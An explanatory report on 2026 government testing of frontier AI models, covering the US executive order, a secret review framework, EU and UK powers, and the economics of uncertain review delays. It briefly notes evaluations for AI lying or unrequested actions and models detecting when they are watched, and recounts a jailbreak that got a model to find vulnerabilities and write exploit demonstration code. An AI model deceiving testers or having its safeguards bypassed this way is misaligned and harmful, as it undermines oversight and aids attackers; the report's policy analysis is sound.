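# Predictable, published standards for government testing of AI models

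## What governments test, and what a developer needs to know in advance

Since 2023 several governments have set up bodies to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Much of this work is pre-deployment evaluation, which examines a model's capabilities or safeguards before the developer releases it. In the United States and Britain, developers take part by agreement. European Union law lets the European Commission demand access to a model, but the Commission does not routinely test models before release. A developer with a planned launch date wants to know whether testers will want to examine its model, what they will judge it on, how long they will take, and what can follow from a bad result. So far, the publicly available information answers these questions only in part.

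### What an evaluation is

In an evaluation, researchers give a model questions, tasks or staged situations and analyse what it does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains that some evaluations measure what a system can do, some look for bad behaviour such as lying or doing things nobody asked it to do, and others examine the company's safety procedures. The main American testing centre looks mainly at risks from cyber attacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

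Capability tests and safeguard tests call for different versions of the same model. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, testers want its safeguards removed, because a model that refuses the task might still be capable of it. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, said in May 2026 that developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards. A safeguard test needs the version that the public will get, with its refusals and filters in place, so that testers can try to get around them. If a developer learns late that its model scored high on a capability test, it may have to strengthen its filters and submit them for another round of safeguard tests.

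Developers run both sorts of test on their own models. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told NPR that they test, fix, test again, and then decide whether to release. The main difference from government testing is that the company picks its own tests and pass mark, then decides whether it has passed. A House of Commons inquiry heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Outside testers can think of attacks that the company's staff missed, and government testers can also draw on secret knowledge. CAISI's agreements allow for testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other agencies taking part.

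Private evaluators are outside the company but work largely on its terms. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". Separately from government testing, six companies have agreed under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

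All of these tests are weak predictors of how a model will behave in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that making results informative outside the test settings is very difficult. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that models increasingly detect when someone is watching them. Conrad Stosz, who chairs an industry group of evaluators, still counts evaluation results among the best evidence the industry has. A score close to the pass mark will therefore often be open to argument, so it matters who chose the pass mark and whether they did so before seeing the score.

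### Who tests, and on what footing

**CAISI** is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and tests models by voluntary agreement. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported that it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, after renegotiating earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, but it had no permanent basis in statute. The government has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White* reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

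The **National Security Agency (NSA)**, the American signals-intelligence service, leads a separate process, created by Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, that focuses on what models can do in cyber operations. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not require licensing or clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies take part.

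**The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI)**, founded in November 2023, cannot legally compel companies to share models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) adds that the institute is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee it access before release. Its access also depends on the US government. In September the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, as a British official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The institute did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 but still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI,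 Anthropic’s new AI models*.

**The European Commission** is the only one of the four with a statutory power to demand access. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, against providers of general-purpose models. Under the text on the Commission's *Article 92* page, the office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission may request access, including to source code. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes this investigative power as covering evaluation before release. However, a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the Commission will not apply the rules while a model is still in testing, unless the model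 gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The office began in late August with formal requests for information, which can lead to an evaluation, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains.

### Four things to know beforehand

**Whether the regime covers the model.** A coverage rule decides which models are subject to a testing regime. These are called covered models. Executive Order 14409 did not define "covered frontier model" and left the decision to a classified process for measuring cyber capability, so a developer may not learn whether its model is covered until someone has tested it. In Europe the categories are public. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* distinguishes the duties that apply to every general-purpose model from the additional duties for models with systemic risk. It is less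 clear when coverage begins, because some lawyers hold that the Act applies only to models already on the market.

A developer needs to know the criteria testers will judge its model on, such as the model's ability to attack computer networks unaided, so that it can run similar tests months ahead and find out roughly where it stands. If it knows only that the review concerns "national security", it has to guess which abilities count.

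The **review clock** is the time allowed for a review, together with the rules for when it starts, pauses and ends. The number of days means little without those rules. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for GPT-6 Astra. It got four business days, or six calendar days, and narrowed its assessment. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, 20 business days or more are often needed. That was a private evaluation, but a government review raises the same issues of what counts as a day and whether the clock stops when the tester is waiting for something.

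Official deadlines cover only part of the process. The American order asks developers for a 30-day window before they release a model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, rather than before public release. Article 92 requires each request to set a deadline for the provider to give access, but it doesn't limit how long the evaluation may then take. Reviews in two countries can also run one after the other, as the American request about the British institute shows, and the second tester then has to wait for the first to finish.

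A developer needs to know what a poor result can lead to, and what happens if time runs out before the reviewer has decided. The European powers are the most explicit. Stan gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman, from an AFP report, as saying that the Commission can require providers to reduce risks and "in extreme cases" restrict, withdraw or recall a model. CAISI says its agreements serve to share information and encourage voluntary improvements. But the terms of a testing agreement don't show everything a poor result could lead to, because a tester that can't block a release may belong to a government that can. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, an action the Service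 treats as distinct from the voluntary review.

### Criterion, method, threshold and test item

People who argue over whether a government should publish its "criteria" often mean different things by the word. A driving test shows the differences. The criteria are what the examiner will assess, such as control of the car and observation of other traffic, and anyone learning to drive can read them in advance. The test method is a drive on public roads with the examiner in the passenger seat. The threshold is the number and seriousness of faults at which the candidate fails. The test items are the particular junctions and manoeuvres on the route, which the examiner does not announce in advance. Learners who know everything except the route can prepare by learning to drive, but if they also knew the route, they could rehearse it and pass without being fit to drive anywhere else.

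A cyber evaluation has the same parts. If the criterion is the ability to attack networks unaided, the method includes the tools the model gets, the number of attempts, whether its safeguards are on, and how testers score its actions. The threshold might be success in a stated share of attempts against a network of stated difficulty. The test items are the specific simulated networks and the flaws testers plant in them. If these items leak, a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or not, and the model's score would then overstate its ability to attack other networks.

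The choice of test method can change whether a model passes. In the Associated Press article *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an AI agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the final booking may pass an agent that made a huge mistake along the way, while a test that follows every step will catch the mistake. A developer that knows the criterion but not the method could therefore expect to pass and then fail. The method also determines what the developer has to prepare. Draft EU rules, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, would have the Commission specify in each decision how the provider must give access and to which components, possibly including the model's weights (its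 learned parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it. Access to weights and infrastructure takes far more preparation than giving a tester a login.

A government can publish any of these parts and hold back the others. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics when it finalised its voluntary framework in August 2026. The need to protect test items cannot by itself justify withholding that much. In Britain, by contrast, the Commons committee puts missing definitions of acceptable harm and missing risk thresholds at the top of its list of gaps, and the government has to settle these before it can publish them.

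### Predictable is not the same as lenient

Asking for predictable testing is different from asking for easy testing, though the two can sound alike. Testing is predictable to the extent that a developer can forecast the course and consequences of a review from the published rules and what it knows about its own model, and lenient to the extent that the rules let models through. A regime that barred every model above a stated score would be severe but easy to forecast. One that approved nearly every model but occasionally stopped a release, and gave its reasons afterwards, would be lax and arbitrary. A regime that never stopped a release would be perfectly predictable but of little use as a check.

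Part of the European scheme is both severe and predictable. A provider that receives an access request under Article 92 faces the heaviest formal penalties of the four regimes, but the request must state its legal basis, its reasons, the deadline for access and the fines for refusing. The published law still leaves room for doubt about external testing. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use external experts to test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), while NPR reports that the Act only recommends it. A developer that budgets for a recommendation may be unprepared if external testing turns out to be mandatory.

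By contrast, the American request to keep new models from British testers, which arose within a voluntary system, may reflect a consistent policy. A senior US official told Politico that it "has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). But the public learned of the policy from press reports, and a developer that had not yet dealt with the White House would have had no published rule to help it plan the order of its reviews.

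## The United States in 2026: testing under unpublished rules

In June 2026 the US government intervened in releases by two companies before it had finished any rules for reviewing new models. It completed a set of rules at the end of July but has kept them secret. The executive order behind the rules, statements from both companies and papers from a lawsuit are public. To learn what the rules contain, outsiders rely on what people briefed at White House meetings told reporters.

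### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model is covered. The Director of the NSA designates covered models after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology adviser and the head of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. Agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials decide how much a developer learns about its own model's result.

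The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. It would let a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to "other trusted partners", but news reports often misstate this. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) describes them as coming before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* mentions 30 days "before release" without saying to whom. The mistake can make a schedule wrong by weeks. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 September and the government uses all 30 days. If the period ran up to public release, the developer could launch on 1 October.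 Under the order's wording, the trusted partners get the model on 1 October, and the order sets no limit on how long they have it before the public does.

The window is also much shorter than the 90-day review contemplated in the May draft. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* describes the final text as a narrowed version of that plan. Officials had fought for weeks over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

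Section 3 ends by disclaiming any power to require licences, but two clauses in section 5 limit how much this protects developers. One preserves the powers that other laws give to departments and agencies, so a department that can already restrict a model still can. The other states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer could not rely on the order in court if its review ran past 30 days or if it thought the NSA had misjudged its model.

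Opinions differed on whether companies would take part. The Congressional Research Service wrote that coverage could have gaps if major developers declined, if the government drew the criteria narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the risks. It also warned that developers who took part might face more probing questions about a model's architecture and training data. Mondaq's article, written for companies and their lawyers, suggested that participation could become close to mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk national security scrutiny and damage to its reputation.

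### Anthropic withdraws two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic made Fable 5 available to the general public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Anthropic received an export control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (2026), a lawyer at the nonprofit Protect Democracy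 told a federal court that the worldwide suspension took effect within ninety minutes, and she called this use of export control authority unprecedented.

According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published after the dispute ended, gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested reproduced the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. If those results are right, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they could not get from other models.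 But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the outcome.

Even a developer that knew the classified cyber threshold might not have foreseen the directive, because the order's benchmarking process measures a model's capabilities, while the directive followed a finding about safeguards. Anthropic pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before they act. It is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. A technique that exposes only what weaker models can already do would score low on the first measure.

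By its own account, Anthropic had worked closely with US officials since April on the approach that became the executive order. In the weeks before release, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company still lost the use of both models three days after launch. Pre-deployment testing had given it information about its safeguards but no assurance about how the government would respond if someone later found a weakness in them.

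Accounts of the suspension give its length as 18 or 19 days, depending on whether they count from the directive to 30 June, when the government lifted the controls, or to 1 July, when Fable 5 returned to users worldwide. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud platforms had to wait for Anthropic to restore access there. Mythos 5 came back in stages. On 26 June, 14 days after the directive, the government approved its return to a set of US organisations. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials to widen access to other American and foreign partners.

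The terms of return were partly technical. Anthropic trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers, and reported that it blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic's post, found both extraordinarily strong.

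Other terms concerned the company's future conduct. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks, according to a DW report citing a letter seen by Reuters. Anthropic's published commitments go further. When a model materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, the company will give designated officials early access to the model and its safeguards and assign technical staff to work alongside the government's evaluators. It will also tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government testing.

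These terms are hard to turn into a rule that another developer could use. The public documents do not show whether the Commerce Department required all of them, or whether 99% was a pass mark or simply the rate the new classifier achieved. A company facing a similar directive would know roughly what Anthropic offered, but not how much of it was necessary.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and argued that the directive met none of those conditions. It also warned that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can currently make a model immune to such jailbreaks.

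### OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked the company to limit the model to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration built its testing framework. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

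A source told Axios that the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the model with Lutnick on 24 June, and Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it. Developers cannot easily plan for either condition. Most cannot freely test Mythos, a competitor's product, to compare their own models with it, and they cannot schedule approvals from all the relevant agencies without a list of them.

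An outsider could not have worked out from OpenAI's own safety thresholds whether the government would ask a company to hold back a model either. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), published on 26 June, rated the models "High" in cybersecurity, one step below the company's top level, "Critical". In OpenAI's tests, Sol, the most powerful version, could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but could not carry out a complete attack unaided against well-defended targets. A rival with a model at the same level would have had no published rule for predicting whether it would receive the same request.

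The limited preview began the same day. About 20 partners were to receive the model, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). The two available descriptions of the government's role differ. The system card refers to trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI told officials who they were. Altman's memo to staff, as quoted by The Information, described the government as "approving access customer by customer". Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports a source's claim that Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval. Two weeks earlier, a competitor had lost two models in an evening, so if the source's claim is accurate, OpenAI had little practical freedom to refuse, whatever the order's clause on licensing provides.

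Altman told staff he had made clear to the government that this was "not our preferred long term model". In a blog post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from users, developers and the people who defend computer networks. It called the limited preview a short-term step towards wider availability and said it would meanwhile work with the administration on the framework and on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

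OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The preview had lasted 13 days, close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had told staff he hoped for. OpenAI could therefore forecast the delay fairly well once it had the request and was talking to officials. A company without those contacts could have relied only on press reports.

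### The framework that the White House kept private

The departments met their deadline for the framework. After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, a White House official announced on 3 August that the framework was complete but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order had classified the benchmarking process but not the framework, and outside observers had expected to see the details. The official said the administration did not intend to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified.

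Officials went through the text with companies at staff-level meetings the next day. Forlini reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended. Companies that weren't invited were not told what the text said, and neither were allied governments wondering whether they might count as trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the meetings then described parts of the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Their account adds detail to the public order and seems to differ from it on the definition of a covered model.

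| | Executive order (public) | Framework, as described to Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Models above a classified threshold of cyber capability | Closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | No mention in the testing provisions | Excluded, with no restriction once released |
| Who decides | NSA Director designates covered models | Officials from several agencies carry out the review |
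| Version to submit | Not specified | As close to public release as possible |
| Security during review | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, detailed access logs |

Axios' sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" had a clear definition. Whether a model is state-of-the-art also depends on what other companies have released. A model that would have led the field in March may be ordinary by September, so a developer would have to predict its competitors' progress as well as its own to know whether its model will be covered. The classified threshold might settle the question in practice, but only for developers whom officials choose to tell.

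Testers have good reason to prefer near-final models, since results from an early version may not hold for the released one. But a developer that learns of a problem at that stage has little time to fix it before the planned launch. The order's offer to determine whether a model "under development" is covered could help developers plan, if officials decide early and still test a near-final version. It is unclear from the order's reported contents whether they will.

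Even the companies at the meeting could not be sure that what they had heard would last. On 5 August The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), smaller and open-source labs feared that the framework would strengthen the largest companies by leading customers to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". Many developers of less advanced systems would fall outside the framework, so they would face no review and could not claim to have passed one.

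Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision to keep the framework private "baffling". He objected to governing such an important technology by secret, voluntary rules.

Without published criteria, developers could still learn from published evaluations, which can reveal what tasks a tester sets and how it scores them. The Associated Press has reported a halt to CAISI's publications, which largely removes that source too. The halt mostly hurts developers without a testing agreement, since those with one can presumably still ask the centre's staff about their methods.

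### The request for the records

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release records unless a legal exemption applies. It sent requests to ONCD, OSTP, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It also asked for the names of participating companies, the legal authority for the framework, and similar records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the agencies had launched in July under the same order.

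El-Mallawany told the court that ONCD had replied on 17 August, saying it would need more than 20 days because it had limited resources to search for the records. OSTP asked her to paste the request into the body of an email because it does not accept attachments. By 1 September the Treasury and the Commerce bureau had not acknowledged receiving a request. Protect Democracy sued that day. According to Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies can release products and which customers get access, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. It sought disclosure by 30 September, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations*.

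The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. ONCD refused in a letter dated 30 October. The most detailed account is Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). Bot Mutiny is a small news site, but it worked from the letter and an accompanying index of the withheld records, both of which Protect Democracy had posted.

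The index lists 30 records totaling 60 pages, and the government withheld every page. One record is the framework, a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is a 24 May draft of the executive order, which the government cites as its record on the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The other 28 are messages to AI labs, nearly all emails, identifying the trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

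Developers can learn something from the dates of those messages, even though the contents are withheld. The messages begin on 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview. That timing fits Altman's description of a government that approves customers better than it fits one that merely receives a list. They continue until 17 September, almost seven weeks after the date on the framework. OpenAI had described the June arrangement as a short-term step, but officials were still clearing partners for pre-release access after the rules were complete. The index does not show how long each clearance took or whether officials turned anyone down.

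The government gave several grounds for secrecy, and their strength varies by record. It argued that the partner lists derive from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national security purposes. That is a plausible reason to withhold names, since a customer testing an unreleased model on its own network may not want attackers to know. For the draft order, it relied on an exemption that protects presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice. Discussion of a draft between ONCD and government lawyers is a typical example of what the exemption covers.

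The case for withholding the whole framework is harder to assess. The government again invoked the exemption for internal deliberation and advice, along with one based on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and one for national security. It warned that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, yet in August a White House official had implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified all or part of it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely. "Deliberation" is also an odd description of a finished text that officials had already gone through with a group of companies, although the protection for presidential communications can extend further. The government maintained that it could not release any part of the document separately. That would rule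 out releasing any passage on when the 30 days begin, even though such a passage would not help an attacker.

Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany describes as CAISI's founding director, argued in August that the federal government should create public, standardised testing tools. In his view, the value of trusted and independent testing standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them. His proposal goes further than Protect Democracy's request, which sought the framework and related records but not the classified tests.

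Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the claimed exemptions as of early November. None of the framework's text appears to have become public by early December, through the courts or a leak.

### Planning a release without the text

Anthropic lost access to its models and OpenAI delayed its launch in June, before the framework existed, so the framework's secrecy could not have caused either disruption. Their experience is evidence of what can happen when a government acts without settled rules. The two releases do not show whether companies can plan well under settled rules that only some of them have seen.

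The framework may now be fairly predictable for the largest developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on the draft, others heard about it in person, and all of them can call the officials involved. Newer labs have no such access, and neither do the developers' investors and customers. They can't check a developer's claim that its review will be over in a month, because they don't know what the review requires. Unpublished rules therefore favor developers with this access, though outsiders can't tell how large the advantage is.

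Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay. In one, the government used export controls against models already on sale; in the other, it made a request before launch. Averaging the 18-day and 13-day delays would therefore not help predict the next one. Both cases also involved models at the top of the field in cyber capability, from companies already in close contact with the White House. Forlini notes that Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber that summer, and she mentions no restriction on its release. The two cases do not establish that the government was wrong to intervene. The delays may have prevented some attacks or none, and the public evidence is too limited to measure their effect.

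A developer planning a release can still draw some precautions from the events of June. Anthropic had to cut off Americans as well as foreigners because it could not verify users' nationality, so a developer that can verify it might keep part of its service running under a similar directive. OpenAI's experience suggests allowing time for a partner preview of unknown length between the government's review and public launch. Both companies also needed staff who could work with officials at short notice while the release was in doubt. These precautions reduce the damage from an intervention but do little to help a developer predict one.

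### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed a public agreement, the White House Accord, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* sets out its four commitments. Each company must set up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, give a team the authority to run those controls, hire an external auditor to check the controls and the team, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the work. Companies choose their own auditors, who don't need a government licence.

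The companies set dates for these steps when they met administration officials on 3 December, according to a White House statement reported by CNA. By 31 December 2026 they are to hire the auditor, form the internal team and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they aim for the board committee to meet by then to review compliance.

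Because the commitments are public, outsiders can check whether the companies keep them. The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, adds that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, could act against a company that breaks its promise. The government's own testing framework is secret, so a company's customers cannot check whether the government followed it.

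The Accord does not specify how the government tests a model or what result it would accept. Its deadlines apply to the companies' internal controls. Cato, which otherwise welcomes the agreement, criticises it for leaving open when, how and on what justification the government may intervene. A developer could meet every deadline in December and January and still not know whether the NSA will designate its next model as covered, or how long its trusted partners will have the model before the public does.

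## Why developers want to plan, and who gains if they can

Developers start spending money and making promises well before they release a frontier model, and a government review of unknown length makes the release date uncertain. They have therefore asked for published standards and deadlines. Developers would clearly benefit from these, but it is less clear how much, or whether smaller competitors, customers and the public would benefit too.

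### What a release date sets in motion

A popular model needs many chips to answer users' requests, and the developer has to reserve them before launch, either in its own data centres or with a cloud company. If the launch is delayed, the developer can use some of those chips for research or its older models, so it doesn't lose their full cost, but it does lose what the new model would have earned on them.

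Customers also need to plan. A business that has built software on one model will want to test the next version before switching, and it has to set aside staff for the work. The developer would like to retire the old model soon after the new one arrives, because running both is expensive, but it has to give customers notice first. If the replacement is then delayed in review, the developer must either keep the old model running on chips it meant for the new one or leave customers with nothing to move to.

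Safety work also depends on knowing the release date. Outside evaluators have to keep staff free for a particular week or two. The developer's safety team has to finish its last tests and the system card, which describes the model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that laws in California and New York require system cards. If a government review could end after ten days or after fifty, the team must either be ready on day ten or risk delaying a model that the government has cleared.

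### What an uncertain delay costs

Suppose a review always takes 30 days in one country. In another, it takes either 10 or 50 days, with equal chance, and the developer learns which only when the review ends. The average is 30 days in both. A developer that must announce a release date in advance and keep it will announce day 30 in the first country and day 50 in the second. Customers in the second country therefore always get the model on day 50, even though half the time the review ends on day 10 and the developer holds a cleared model for 40 days.

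A less cautious firm could announce an earlier date and accept that it might miss it. Let *a* be the cost of each day that a cleared model waits for its announced date, and let *b* be the cost of each day that the launch runs late. If the firm announces day *d*, somewhere between 10 and 50, its expected cost is

½ × *a* × (*d* − 10) + ½ × *b* × (50 − *d*).

If a late day costs more than an idle one, the firm should announce day 50 and accept an average of 20 idle days, at an expected cost of 20*a*. If an idle day costs more, it should announce day 10 and accept an average of 20 late days, at an expected cost of 20*b*. The firm would have neither cost in the first country, where the average review is no shorter, so the cost comes from the uncertainty.

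A review that is faster on average can be worse for planning. Suppose nine reviews in ten take 10 days and the tenth takes 50, for an average of 14 days. A firm that can't miss its announced date must announce day 50, so it would prefer the country where every review takes 30 days. A firm that can miss its date would announce day 10 and risk being late, unless a late day costs it more than nine times as much as an idle day.

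All of this depends on the developer promising a launch date in advance. A developer that can launch as soon as it gets clearance, without having announced a date, gains as much from the 10-day reviews as it loses from the 50-day ones. But it has to hold chips in reserve from day 10, and its customers have to be ready at short notice. The loss also shrinks if the reviewers can tell the developer early, for example on day 5, that the review will be long.

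Uncertainty can also deter a firm from investing. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck analysed investments that a firm can postpone but can't undo. By waiting, the firm may learn something that saves it from a bad investment. It loses that chance once it invests, and Dixit and Pindyck count the loss as part of the cost of investing. The expected return therefore has to exceed the outlay by enough to cover that loss.

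In another invented case, a firm can spend $100 million on equipment that is useful only for one launch. The equipment will bring in $160 million if the review is quick and $60 million if it drags on, with equal chance. That averages $110 million, so the average profit from buying today is $10 million. If the firm waits for the review to end, it will buy only after a quick one, and will then make $60 million, less perhaps $10 million for the late start. Since it makes $50 million half the time and nothing the other half, waiting earns it $25 million on average, which is better than buying today. If it had known for certain that the equipment would bring in $110 million, it would have bought at once.

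I would not expect the effect to be this strong for most spending on AI.

Developers can use chips for other work if a launch slips, so they recover much of what they spent on them. A developer in a close race may also lose its market while it waits. The effect should be strongest for spending that serves a single launch, including what a customer spends to rebuild its software around a new model.

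### What happened when the FDA published guidelines

The best evidence on published review criteria comes from medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, before anyone can sell them. Stern (2014), in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, studied 847 devices that firms submitted between 1977 and 2007 and the FDA later approved. They fell into 249 product codes, which are narrow groups the agency defines by design and function. Stern compared the first device in each code with the first one submitted after its approval. The earlier devices spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer under review. By her rough calculation, a delay of that length adds about 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

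Drugs show the opposite pattern, with slightly faster reviews for the first in a group. Stern points out that the FDA's requirements for a drug application are specific, whereas evidence for a device can come from many kinds of trial, and a firm may not know which kind the agency will accept. She recounts the case of Acorn Cardiovascular, which believed in 2002 that its heart device was close to approval. The FDA recommended a much larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

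Pioneers may wait longer because reviewers need time to understand new technology. Stern could test this with heart devices because the FDA sometimes opens a new product code for a variation on a technology it already knows. The first device in a code still took 5 to 7 months longer, even after she controlled for whether the technology was new. She found no significant effect of new technology itself, but her estimate was too imprecise to rule out a delay of several months.

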